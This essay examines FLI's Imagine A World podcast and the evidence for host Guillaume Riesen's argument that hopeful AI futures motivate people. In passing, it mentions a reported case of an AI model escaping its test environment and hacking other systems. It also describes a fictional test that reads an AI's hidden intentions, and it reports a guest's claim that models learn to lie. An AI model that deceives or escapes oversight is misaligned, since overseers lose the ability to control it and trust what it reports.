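# Guillaume Riesen's case for hopeful AI futures on the podcast Imagine A World

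## From FLI's 2022 contest to a podcast in 2023

*Imagine A World* (2023) is an eight-episode podcast from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) about futures in which advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has turned out well. Its host, Guillaume Riesen, interviewed prizewinners from FLI's 2022 contest to invent such futures. Each entry was a worldbuild, a detailed imagined world set in 2045, with its history, stories and explanations. Riesen also argues on the podcast for taking hopeful futures seriously.

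The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that the physicist Anthony Aguirre co-founded in 2014, according to Silicon Flatirons' short profile *Anthony Aguirre*. It works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology, and to promote uses of them that benefit life on Earth. When FLI announced the contest in January 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, its staff remarked that people often take it for an "existential risk organisation", one concerned only with human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. They wrote that reducing such risks was half the mission, and that the contest came largely out of the other half, promoting beneficial uses of technology.

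Little is on record about Riesen. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode on a world called Core Central, he mentions a background in neuroscience and cognitive science. He is very probably the Guillaume Riesen who took a doctorate in neurosciences at Stanford, though only the name and the field connect the two. In *Human perception of intermediately-fusible visual stimuli*, Riesen (2020) studied what people see when their two eyes receive different images. The brain either blends the images or switches between them, and he found that some still images produce both effects over time. *In the Spotlight*, a Stanford profile (Lee, 2019), describes a student who made prize-winning science videos and hoped to work in education. This background fits the job of drawing ideas out of guests, though it doesn't include training in AI policy or forecasting.

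### Existential hope

The contest's optimism has a technical precedent in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) were trying to fix the definition of an existential catastrophe when they found a positive counterpart to it.

The simplest definition of existential catastrophe counts only extinction. Suppose a totalitarian regime rules the whole Earth for thousands of years with no possibility of revolt, until a supervolcano kills everyone. Under this definition, the catastrophe is the eruption, though most of the damage was done when the regime took over. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition handles this case because it also covers the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. But it has trouble with a regime that leaves a slight chance of escape. If people do escape, the loss wasn't permanent, so the takeover doesn't count as a catastrophe,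 even though everyone had every reason to dread it.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord answer this by measuring expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of expected value. Suppose, for illustration, that a free future is worth 100, an unfree one is worth nothing, and the chance of a free one is 80%, so expected value is 80. If the regime takes power and the chance drops to 5%, expected value falls to 5, which is a catastrophe. If escape then becomes impossible, the fall from 5 to zero is a second catastrophe. If people instead escape, expected value rises sharply.

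They call a leap of that kind an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. Existential hope is the chance of such an event. Their other example is the origin of life.

On this definition, reaching a good future would add little expected value if it had been nearly certain all along. Getting safely through the arrival of very powerful AI therefore counts as a eucatastrophe only for someone who thinks humanity might well fail, so an organisation can hope for that outcome and still worry about AI.

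FLI took up the phrase on its main podcast in December 2018, when the host Ariel Conn spoke to six guests for the episode *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond*. They included Aguirre, his co-founder Max Tegmark, and Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit. Conn explained that FLI works on catastrophic risks because its staff are confident that a magnificent future lies beyond them. Tegmark complained that people had worked on making technology powerful but had neglected how to steer it and where to go with it. Aguirre doubted that moral argument would soon stop people eating meat, but thought a cheaper, healthier and equally tasty substitute might.

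That episode already covered worldbuilding and the question of how one shared vision could hold the values of billions of people. FLI repeated the exercise a year later in *Existential Hope in 2020 and Beyond with the FLI Team* (2019). The Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Podcast* also devoted a special episode to the contest, with Aguirre and his FLI colleague Anna Yelizarova as guests.

### The rules for 2045

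Entrants could not invent just any good world. On the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page, FLI set seven ground rules:

- The year is 2045.
- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is advancing fast, and AI is transforming the world one sector at a time.
- The US, the EU and China have kept a steady, if uneasy, balance of power.
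- India, Africa and South America are rising quickly as major players.
- Challenges remain, but humanity has avoided major wars and every other kind of global catastrophe.
- Life in 2045 is no dystopia, and the outlook is bright.

The contest defined AGI as an AI at least as good as a human at every task. The podcast later used a slightly stricter definition, a system more capable than a human at all tasks. In each entry, AGI had to arrive by 2040, and the world had to be in decent shape afterward.

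An entry had four parts. The first was a timeline with at least two events, such as a treaty or a new institution, and one figure, such as a change in life expectancy, for every year from 2022 to 2045. FLI marked down incomplete timelines and disqualified any that covered fewer than ten years. The second part was two short stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each following one person through a day in 2045. The third was a set of answers to fourteen questions, mostly in under 250 words each, and the fourth was a piece of art, video, music or other non-text work.

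The contest rules fixed a good outcome in advance and left entrants to explain how the world reached it. The first of the fourteen questions assumed that AGI had existed for years and that humans were still alive, and entrants had to explain how their world kept it safe and controlled. Other questions covered how the world avoided an AI arms race, who held power over national decisions, and whether wealth had become more or less equal. Entrants also had to give the life expectancy of the richest 1% and of the poorest 20%. They had to name human rights that the US respected less than it did in 2022, which made it hard to present a perfect world. FLI told entrants that they were not making predictions, and that their worlds had to be believable and internally consistent but not necessarily likely.

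Several commenters beneath the Future of Life Institute's announcement thought that no believable world was possible under these rules. They expected superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a couple of years of AGI, and could not see how three great powers would still be in balance after five. One of the people behind the rules replied that such a fast takeoff was not guaranteed, and that forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting site, then put the probability of a takeoff lasting more than sixty months at about 20%. Another commenter sketched a timetable in which the economy doubles over eight years, growing about 9% a year, before it ever doubles in two. On this timetable, if AGI means the AI that exists when growth first reaches 9%, and that happens halfway through the slow doubling, more than six years remain before the world becomes unrecognisable. A critic answered that even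 this pace would disrupt geopolitics.

A one-in-five chance is enough to count as "plausible", the only standard FLI had set. The steady balance of power is harder to defend than the five years.

A different complaint in the same thread seems more damaging. It was that people who must reach a good ending will change whatever makes it easier to reach, including things nobody controls. They will assume that AI improves slowly, or that alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want) is simple. The commenter compared this to asking for optimistic stories about COVID in January 2020. Writers would have imagined a milder virus and better masks, and policies based on their stories would have failed. The proposed remedy was to make entrants start from a realistic world and reach the good one through actions, however difficult. Many of FLI's questions encourage this by asking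 "how", but the seven ground rules don't stop entrants from assuming that alignment is easy.

### Prizes and judging

FLI offered $20,000 for first place, $10,000 to each of two runners-up, $2,000 to each of five third-place entries and $1,000 to each of ten fourth-place entries. The judges could also give up to five extra awards of $2,000 each. These prizes add up to at most $70,000, but FLI advertised up to $100,000, presumably to leave room for a bonus that grew with team size. A team of five would get double the listed prize, so each member would receive two fifths of what a solo winner would. FLI wanted to encourage people to work together and not penalize them for sharing a prize.

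The contest opened on 1 January 2022 and closed to entries on 15 April, about seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It drew 144 teams, made up of 352 people from 44 countries. The judges had a month to choose twenty finalists, whose worlds FLI put online. The public then had a month to vote and comment before the judges settled the ranking in June.

### Why FLI wanted hopeful worlds

Aguirre and Yelizarova gave their reasons in the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), a podcast interview from that February. Aguirre's main argument compares a society to a person. Someone with no long-term goals can get by from day to day, but will have a very different life from someone who has them. He thought societies had lately stopped setting such goals and were letting technology and markets carry them along while they tried to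 ride it out, which he called a "very disempowered" way to look at the world. He did not expect anyone to end up living in one of the contest's worlds, but he thought people need a goal to know what to start on now, even if they never reach it.

He did not object to imagining disasters. Parents imagine everything that could go wrong for a child, which is how they keep the child from being run over. But a parent who imagined only disasters would never weigh a risk against an opportunity.

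The comparison is imperfect because a person has one life to plan, while a society contains millions of people who want different things. Yelizarova acknowledged this. She said that even agreeing on a future would be a huge challenge, and that this was one reason to invite scientists, policy researchers, artists and writers from far outside FLI's usual circle. She also thought hopeful futures were much harder to imagine than bad ones, because a detailed good world has to include answers to today's most pressing problems. She believed, without citing research, that watching and reading a lot of dystopian fiction affects how people see the world, and that they would work harder for a future they looked forward to.

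Aguirre had better support for his claim that worldbuilding produces usable ideas. In 2019 FLI brought 40 or 50 people together at a meeting called the Augmented Intelligence Summit, where they role-played and wrote stories under similar ground rules. The meeting produced the idea of an AI assistant with a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in its user's interest like that of a doctor or lawyer, and led to two published papers. Aguirre doubted that he and his colleagues would have thought along those lines otherwise, and he credited the concrete detail. Imagining a character in a self-driving car, he said, raises questions that abstract discussion misses, such as who owns the car and whether it spies on a passenger who has been drinking. This is a single case, described by someone who helped run the exercise, but the idea and the papers exist.

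The January announcement adds a more tactical motive, which was to improve FLI's own messaging. Its staff had noticed that vivid descriptions of danger can make an audience react to the possibility of disaster, however improbable, and turn against a technology altogether. Telling people that the danger can be reduced doesn't help much, because they have no reason to accept any danger without some idea of the benefit. FLI admitted that it was short of good descriptions of that benefit.

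### Eight worlds and a question

The podcast came out more than a year after the prizes, in the same year as FLI's open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. FLI released two episodes on 5 September 2023, then one a week until 17 October. Each episode is about an hour long and covers one world, with one or more of its creators as guests.

| Released in 2023 | World | Prize | In a phrase |
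|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September | Peace Through Prophecy | Second | new ways of governing, with help from AI |
| 5 September | Crossing Points | Second | technology that takes account of overlooked people |
| 12 September | Core Central | Second | one AI network for a uniting world |
| 19 September | Digital Nations | Not specified | countries without territory |
| 26 September | To Light | First | tests that expose an AI's intentions before release |
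| 3 October | AI for the People | Third | power for citizens, and conversation with animals |
| 10 October | Hall of Mirrors | Third | AGI at a distance, society in separate bubbles |
| 17 October | Computing Counsel | Third | AI advisers that improve people's decisions |

FLI had advertised two second prizes, but its episode descriptions give three worlds second place. Core Central, at least, did win second place. Its makers, researchers at two Cambridge centres, reported the award in *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

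In the *Imagine A World Podcast* trailer, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) invites listeners to ask themselves after every episode, "is this a world you'd want to live in?" It asks those who answer no what they would prefer. The second question is more demanding because disliking a world isn't enough to answer it.

FLI also says in the trailer, in every episode description and at the start of the Core Central recording that it endorses none of the ideas. It could not have endorsed them all, because the worlds contradict one another. Core Central gathers the most powerful AI into a single system, while AI for the People gives power to randomly selected citizens. The disclaimer applies to the worlds and what the guests say about them, but not to the premise of the series, that imagining good futures with AI is worthwhile, which FLI had been defending in its own name since 2018.

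## What Riesen argued on air, and the evidence for it

Riesen never sets out his case for hopeful futures in one piece. Most of it comes in about eight minutes of the Future of Life Institute's episode on To Light, the world that won first prize. He is talking there to its creator, Mako Yass, a New Zealander with a background in programming and analytic philosophy. Another part comes near the end of the episode, when he turns to what worldbuilding is for. Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

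1. Dystopian stories of the future are too common, especially stories about AI and robots.
2. These stories may show real risks, but "risk communication is at its most powerful when it's paired with hope".
3. Imagining a future that people want motivates them to make the changes it needs, and helps them deal with the problems in the way.
4. Worldbuilding can therefore serve writers and filmmakers, and also technical people who want to reach policymakers or the public.
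5. The imagined worlds must not turn into an "unrealistic utopia".

Riesen mostly speaks as "we", meaning FLI, so these are the institute's reasons as well as his own. He is least sure of the claim about motivation, which he introduces as "the hope, I think", and he asks Yass whether it is a reasonable mechanism to aim for. Yass says "absolutely" but adds no evidence. When Riesen asks for examples, Yass can't think of much helpful utopian fiction, although he earlier credited *Terra Ignota*, a semi-utopian series of novels, with preparing him to write To Light.

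Riesen's case depends heavily on that hypothesis. If frightening stories already led people to do the right things, it would hardly matter how common they were.

### How often AI is the villain

About half of the AI characters in films are villains, and that share has stayed roughly level for seventy years, according to Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*. The newsletter's author trained a model to read more than 24,000 film summaries from Wikipedia, pick out AI characters and sort them into friends and foes. The title of DW's *Why AI is almost always the bad guy in movies* (2025) repeats the usual complaint about films, but "almost always" is too strong. Films with AI in them have grown to nearly 15% of mainstream films this decade, so audiences now see more AI villains and more friendly robots. The Conversation's *What 70 years of AI on film can tell us* also points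 to more positive portrayals in recent decades. If Stat Significant's count is right, these have increased at about the same rate as the villains.

Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, found a similar balance using a different method. They collected 565 pages of synopses of 113 films about AI and used software to group passages with similar vocabulary. The largest group, with 27% of the classified text, was about machines that threaten people, as in the *Terminator* films. The next, with 22%, was about machines that fight on the human side, mostly in *Star Wars*. These are shares of text, not films, and a few long franchises strongly affect them.

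*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) gives a much bleaker figure. The three researchers, all at Google DeepMind and one also at Princeton, had a language model recall key decisions by machines in 824 works, mostly science fiction. They then asked people which choices they would want a machine to make. On the questions that people had labelled, the fictional machine's choice was acceptable only 21.2% of the time. But the researchers had asked the model for works in which a machine makes an ethical or unethical decision, and had used the turning points of the plot. A robot that behaves well except for one bad decision would therefore look worse by this measure than in a count of villains.

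None of these figures measures dystopia exactly, since a film can have a murderous robot in an otherwise pleasant world. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study stories about AI, come nearer to Riesen's subject in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*. They surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | Matching fear |
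|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Losing one's identity |
| A life free of work | Becoming redundant |
| AI that fulfils one's desires | People no longer needing one another |
| Power over others | AI turning against its makers |

Control connects each hope to its fear. The Royal Society, Britain's science academy, found a similar pattern in four workshops it ran with a Cambridge research centre in 2017 and 2018, which involved more than 150 experts. The resulting report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, describes popular portrayals in the English-speaking West as either exaggeratedly optimistic or melodramatically pessimistic. This suggests that stories between the extremes are scarce, which supports Riesen's warning against utopias at least as well as his complaint about dystopias.

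More hopeful stories might not leave people more hopeful, either. In *Scary Robots*, Cave and Coughlan report a nationally representative UK survey about eight common stories of AI's future, four optimistic and four pessimistic. Only two excited people more than they worried them, one in which AI makes life easier and one in which it makes life longer. The other two optimistic stories caused more concern than excitement.

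News coverage of AI differed from fiction, at least before ChatGPT. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of public opinion in eight countries, cites an analysis that found the *New York Times* consistently more optimistic than pessimistic about AI. The fiction matters because, in a survey the study also cites, 58% of respondents got information about AI from films, television and social media.

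Riesen asked Yass why dystopias are so common. Yass thought writers believe that showing a problem will motivate people to solve it. He wasn't sure how true this was, "but enough writers believe it that that's what you get". The Royal Society's experts gave a more practical reason, which is that stories need conflict and a perfect world makes a dull one. Studios also approve films that resemble earlier films, which helps explain why the *Terminator* series has shaped public ideas of AI since 1984.

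Yass had given a version of the same explanation a few minutes earlier, when he and Riesen were discussing the robot armies of films like *The Matrix*. Riesen said these were not what AI safety researchers worry about. Yass agreed that there would never be two armies, because a superintelligent AI could use disease, for example, and the contest would end much sooner. He said writers give humans a fighting chance because the film would otherwise be very short.

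A film about a robot war can leave its audience afraid of the wrong thing, which seems to me a better objection to dystopian fiction than how common it is. The Royal Society report raises a similar concern, that false fears draw attention away from problems that are harder to dramatise, such as biased decisions or weak digital infrastructure.

### Fear, hope and support for safeguards

A message can pair risk with hope by telling people that they can avert the danger, for instance through regulation, or by showing them how good life with AI could be. FLI's contest was about the second, but most of the evidence in favour of pairing concerns the first.

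Health researchers have studied this longest. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 papers covering more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by about 0.29 standard deviations on average, a modest effect. They worked better when they also told people they could do something about the threat, and the researchers found no conditions in which they backfired. These findings are hard to apply to AI because someone reading an article can't make an AI system safe the way a smoker can stop smoking. Readers can support a law or sign a petition, but the benefit is distant and depends on many other people.

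The most direct test on AI is Johanna's Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three explained how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. One focused only on the risks, another highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and a mixed version moved from fear to hope.

The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most, increasing the share who rated it "extremely high" from 2% to 9%. The mixed article had the second-largest effect. The frightening article also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most, while hopeful feelings reduced that support. All three articles increased support for regulation compared with reading no article. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences between the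 three were not statistically significant. Both the hopeful and the frightening articles made readers more likely to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about the risks.

The mixed article is the closest of the three to what Riesen recommends, but it didn't come first on any of these measures. This doesn't refute the recommendation, because she used only one article for each tone, and some other difference between the articles could explain the results. She also warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Still, if pairing fear with hope were clearly the most powerful approach, these results would probably show some sign of it.

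When FLI launched the contest, its staff thought that telling people a danger can be reduced does little good unless they also see the benefit. In her experiment, belief that regulation would work seemed to matter even more than fear did for supporting it. Both can be true, because FLI was worried about people rejecting a technology altogether and she was measuring support for rules, but a message that serves one purpose may not serve the other.

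A larger experiment suggests that the two can conflict. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect and more willing to subsidise AI-based technology, but less supportive of regulation. This counts against the idea that attractive pictures of AI will build support for making it safe, though the environment is a narrow topic, and a worldbuild full of treaties and inspections might have a different effect from a message that credits the technology itself.

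Campaigners have mostly tried to get around the weakness of extinction warnings in another way, by talking about harms closer to home. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of eighteen messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk came last overall. The researchers suggest that existential risk messages did poorly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and have no experience of anything like an AI takeover.

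But their method only compares the messages with one another. A message can rank last among the six and still change minds, as Johanna's frightening article did when she compared it with no article. All six themes were harms, so the test can't show how a hopeful message would have done.

The most recent findings are in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a consultancy's summary of focus groups from July and August 2026. It reports one story in favour of safety guardrails that worked with conservative and liberal men and women. The story consists entirely of problems, arranged from the familiar to the strange. It starts with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then moves to an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and then to future catastrophes.

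Lara Mani agrees with Riesen that a message should contain both hope and fear, and she has more experience of the question than anyone else on the podcast. She studies how to communicate global catastrophic risks at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and she brought together the team behind Core Central. In the Future of Life Institute's episode on that world, she tells Riesen that hope can counteract fear and make people a little more motivated. Her judgement fits the health research. The experiments on AI support a weaker claim, that a message should give people a reason to think action would work and that the best tone depends on the message's purpose.

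### Whether a good future motivates anyone

The strongest evidence against Riesen's hypothesis comes from the psychologist Gabriele Oettingen, who separates expecting a good outcome from daydreaming about it. *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future* (Oettingen and Mayer, 2002) followed graduates looking for work. Those who expected to succeed did better over the next two years, while those who often fantasized about success sent fewer applications, received fewer offers and earned less. *Positive Fantasies about Idealized Futures Sap Energy* (Kappes and Oettingen, 2011) tested whether such fantasies cause people to do less. Students who were asked to imagine the coming week going ideally felt less energetic and got less done than other students. A plausible explanation is that people who vividly imagine a success already enjoy part of it.

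Oettingen's remedy, which she calls mental contrasting, is to imagine the good outcome and then the main obstacle to it. This increases effort only in people who think they have a good chance of succeeding, and it tends to make others give up.

This is close to what FLI asked entrants to do, since they had to explain how their worlds got past an arms race and kept AGI under control. It also supports Riesen's warning about utopias, because a world without obstacles is the kind of fantasy that reduced effort in the experiments. But the experiments were about private goals like jobs and grades, and people listening to a podcast about AGI usually have no similar task to put less effort into. The finding that people have to think a good future is achievable probably still applies, and many people who know about AI risk doubt that it is.

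Climate action is a closer comparison than job-hunting because it also requires many people to act together for the future. In *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised support for climate policy the most, by 2.6%. Information meant to provoke negative emotions increased people's sharing of a message the most, by 12.1%. None of the interventions increased the effort people put into a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several reduced it.

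Of these, the letter most resembles worldbuilding. Its 2.6% gain is small, and it comes from a topic where people already know the proposed policies. With AI they often don't, so opinions may be easier to shift, but there is also less that a motivated person can do.

Trippenbach and colleagues credit several films that show something going wrong with drawing attention to an issue and mobilising the public, including *The Day After* (1983), about nuclear war, and *Blackfish* (2013), about captive killer whales. This gives some support to the writers whom Yass doubted. The researchers add that *The Day After* worked on people who had seen pictures of Hiroshima or remembered the Second World War, and that an AI takeover has no such precedent. By the same reasoning, a good future with AGI has no precedent either.

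Yass's own world relies on fear at its turning point. Researchers learn to read an AI system's real expectations, and Riesen pictures them finding a system that expects humans to be extinct within fifty years of its release. The shock helps create a worldwide alliance to build safe AI. Riesen noticed the irony and called the test "the ultimate motivating dystopian fiction".

Riesen's hypothesis is better supported when applied to the people who build the worlds. Yass said that before the contest he saw no solution to the geopolitical problem and could only hope that companies would do the right thing. By working backwards from a good outcome, he found one possible solution, though it wasn't guaranteed to work. He said that without such an exercise, people end up with a very narrow idea of what is possible.

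Mani laughed when Riesen asked how her team had balanced hope and fear, because they had found it so hard. They worked at centres that study risk, and some had never tried to think optimistically about the future. They held back for much of the process. Once they relaxed, she found thinking this way refreshing, and it suggested new ways of talking about risk. With FLI's 2019 meeting, where similar exercises led to two papers, that makes three accounts of people who got ideas from building a hopeful world. All three come from people who chose to take part and spent days or weeks on the work, whereas a podcast listener only hears an hour of conversation.

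### Reaching policymakers and researchers

Stories can get a policymaker's attention. In late 2021, two scholars who run an AI governance lab at Purdue University studied US state legislators and found that stories about AI's effects on society engaged the legislators as well as expert information did. They describe the work in LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). The study measured interest, which doesn't always lead to action.

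Mani acknowledged that gap. Before COVID, she told Riesen, many serious exercises rehearsed a pandemic, and the people who ran them produced long lists of recommendations. "And that's where they stay," she said, because governments quite often don't adopt them. She nonetheless believes in the method. Her centre had spent about three years on *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which players lead a country or an AI company and make its decisions. She likes it because players feel the risk as their own, but she said the field still has a long way to go in understanding what is effective. If exercises designed for officials rarely change policy, a podcast for the general public will probably do so less often.

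Fiction has had a more traceable influence on technical work. Sermanet and colleagues used the scenes in their benchmark to generate rules for robots, then combined the rules into "constitutions", lists of principles given to a model with its instructions. With a constitution, a model's choices matched human judgements 95.8% of the time, up from 79.4% without one. Under prompts meant to push the model into bad behaviour, adding a constitution raised the figure from 23.3% to 92.3%.

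Much of that fiction showed machines behaving badly, so the researchers hardly needed hopeful stories. But they noticed that some of the raw rules tended towards conflict. One, from *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play about a robot uprising, forbade a robot to start violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense". A wider range of stories might have helped.

Influence of this kind isn't always welcome. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal mentions a 100-page US Navy report that referred to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. She found this "slightly terrifying", since Asimov invented the laws as a storytelling device.

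Hopeful stories can do damage too when policymakers and the public take them as forecasts. The Royal Society report cites Lewis Strauss, chair of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who promised in 1954 that nuclear power would be "too cheap to meter". Such hype raised expectations the technology couldn't meet, and people were still citing his promise decades later as an example of an inflated claim. Some experts at the workshops thought fear had been partly helpful in the same field, because it led engineers to build safety into their work.

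## The questions to guests, and how plausible their worlds were

At least six of Riesen's eight interviews follow the same plan. He asks how the team formed and what inspired it, what life is like in its world and who does badly there, and how the world differs from popular portrayals of AI. Near the end, he narrates a passage that hardly changes between episodes, in which he says worldbuilding "has great potential to make a positive future feel more attainable". He then asks the guests what they hope their work will do.

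So the listener hears the claim stated as fact before any guest has commented on it, and guests who had won prizes for hopeful worlds were unlikely to disagree. Their answers are better evidence of how the exercise helped them, and of how much luck their imagined futures needed, than of whether the claim is true.

### Who built the worlds, and who loses in them

The guests' answers to the opening questions show that entrants didn't need to be experts in AI. In the Future of Life Institute's episode on AI for the People, Chi Rainer Bornfree, a writer with a doctorate in rhetoric, describes doubting having enough expertise to enter. Yass entered because he saw people calling the contest's requirements impossible and noticed flaws in their reasoning. Mark L., the guest in the institute's episode on Computing Counsel, works in machine learning but entered mainly to practice writing. He showed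 his timeline to a weekly art club and cut the least plausible parts after hearing members' comments.

Tracey Kamande co-founded a Kenyan company that teaches children science. In the Future of Life Institute's episode on Digital Nations, she says AI had seemed abstract to her, something for other people to talk about, until she worked on the project. Riesen hopes for this effect, though again it happened to someone who helped build a world. It didn't happen to Michael Vassar, who led the team behind Hall of Mirrors. He had fun and made some of his ideas more concrete, but his view of where the world is heading had barely changed since the language model GPT-3 came out in 2020.

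Questions about daily life relate to the last part of Riesen's case, that a hopeful world mustn't be an unrealistic utopia. In To Light, a drug called Bright Moss cures most diseases, but some people refuse it and still age and die. Yass calls every such death a tragedy, but he thinks a good future has to let people refuse. The Future of Life Institute's episode on Crossing Points features an Indonesian grandfather whose very advanced health system can't understand his dialect. In Computing Counsel, AI tailors entertainment to each viewer so well that some can't stop watching. Bornfree expects heartbreak, illness and clogged toilets to still exist in 2045, and says humanity only needs a pass on climate change and AI safety, not an A+.

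More people lose out in Hall of Mirrors than in any of the other worlds. Vassar once ran the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk. In the Future of Life Institute's episode on his world, he describes a population split into separate media bubbles. The largest is Chinese, and life expectancy in China is well over 100. He guesses that the second largest consists of hundreds of millions of people "trapped in pornographic universes", whose minds AI effectively controls. AI could replace white-collar workers, but most organisations keep them on, and they spend their time on office politics and recovering from it with AI therapists. It's hard to imagine anyone working towards this world.

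Riesen asked his guests about popular portrayals of AI. Yass disliked stories in which AI arrives gradually, with robots a little below human level doing everyday jobs for years. He thought AGI might arrive about four years after self-driving cars. Mark L. objected that fictional assistants are usually flat characters. He attributed this to a lack of time, since audiences quickly understand what a flat robot is for.

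Bornfree complained that language models learn from what people have written, so a model trained on many apocalyptic stories about AI might treat the apocalypse as the most likely thing for an AI to bring about. Bornfree offered no evidence for this, but if it's right, the number of dystopian stories matters even if they never change a human reader's mind, and Riesen's complaint about them no longer depends on his hypothesis about motivation.

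Vassar objected to the idea of optimism and pessimism. He said people should try to have true beliefs, and that they often mistake useful information for bad news. Suppose scientists discovered that apples cause cancer. Most people would be dismayed, but the cancer rate would be the same, and they could lower their risk by giving up apples. By this reasoning, an accurate warning about AI is good news, and a dystopian story is only a problem if it's wrong. The example also shows why Riesen wants to add hope, because most people would hear only that they had been poisoning themselves.

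### Media, experts and readers

After the narration, Riesen asks the guests what popular media should take from their world, what expertise they would like others to bring, and what should stay with readers long afterwards. He asks all three questions in nearly the same words about Crossing Points and Hall of Mirrors, and drops or rewords some of them elsewhere. A dash in the table means he didn't ask the question.

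| World | For popular media | Expertise wanted | To stay with readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Light | Not sure yet | How technology and politics interact | – |
| Crossing Points | Ordinary lives around the world; cooperation | Economists; people the technology affects | Whose voice is telling the story |
| Hall of Mirrors | A more balanced picture of China | Bodywork, yoga, psychedelic therapy | People can make sense of what could happen |
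| Digital Nations | – | – | Good intentions; room for disagreement |
| AI for the People | AI joined to the human body | Artists and activists, or a random panel | Another world is possible |
| Computing Counsel | Minds subtly unlike our own | – | Start a project with friends now |

The media question has a practical purpose, since FLI ends the episodes by offering to help storytellers with the science. The answers are more about people than technology. The Crossing Points team wanted fewer stories about what rich people will do with autonomous drones. Kamande, who had watched *Star Trek* and *Star Wars* when she was younger, said their ideas would have seemed less foreign if more African women had explained them. This is a difficulty for Riesen's narration, because a future may not feel attainable to viewers who see nobody like themselves in it.

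Mark L. suggested that fiction could also have an effect when someone describes an exciting technology and someone else decides to build it, as may have happened with the communicators in *Star Trek* and flip phones. This would take only an inventor, rather than the many people who must act under Riesen's hypothesis, but the inventor might choose a dangerous idea as easily as a good one.

The question about expertise gave guests a chance to admit what they didn't know. The Crossing Points team's answer was the most useful because it showed which assumption to check first. None of its members is an economist, so they couldn't judge whether their world's universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would work. They also wanted to hear from the people AI affects, not only from those who want to build and sell it. They added that the people affected are busy with other things, so researchers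 should pay them properly rather than give them a five-pound voucher for somewhere they have never been.

Bornfree began by asking for philosophers, novelists, artists and activists, then wondered whether expertise was the right criterion. The alternative was a panel of people drawn by lot from around the world, who would learn about AI and then discuss what safeguards and goals they wanted. AI for the People also uses selection by lot to choose lawmakers.

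Yass gives the clearest example of an idea that came out of the exercise. In the Future of Life Institute's episode on To Light, he explains his answer to the geopolitical problem. Researchers find where an AI system stores its knowledge and learn to decode it, so they can question the system without going through the part that talks to people. The system doesn't detect the questions, so it has to answer as it would answer itself. If it predicts a catastrophe, that finding frightens the world into an alliance. Virtual reality also helps, because by 2037 the average user wears VR glasses for almost 90% of the waking day, and people meet outsiders so easily that rival organisations struggle to stay separate.

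Riesen asked what would make researchers look for such unwelcome results. Yass replied that researchers don't want to die, but he conceded that organisations don't always act accordingly, and suggested vast public funding for alignment work. He also warned that the test could be very difficult with large language models, which he thinks learn to lie before they learn to care about the truth. The political step looks at least as difficult, because a government that saw the result might decide that only its rival's system was dangerous, or keep the finding secret.

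Peace Through Prophecy deals with the same problem through uncertainty instead of fear. The Future of Life Institute's notes on the episode describe "a whole garden of governance systems" in this world, many of them supported by AI. Two of its makers, Jackson Wagner and Holly Oatley, suggest that countries may find it easier to agree while AI is changing fast, because none can tell whether it will win or lose. They compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their place in it. The argument works only while the uncertainty lasts, so it doesn't apply to a country that believes it is ahead.

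### The odds of Hall of Mirrors

Wagner sees Hall of Mirrors as an attempt to answer the question behind his own world, which is how a civilisation so bad at acting wisely together could cope with superintelligent AI. Vassar thinks it probably couldn't. He calls his world fairly close to a best case, and puts the chance that the system he describes would fall apart well before reaching that point at more than 70%, perhaps more than 80%.

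In this world, the dollar more or less collapses in the 2030s. Most people owe more than they own and live on credit that the authorities keep extending. Kidnapping gangs keep some of the best records of who is rich. A few large companies and their essential workers provide for people's material needs.

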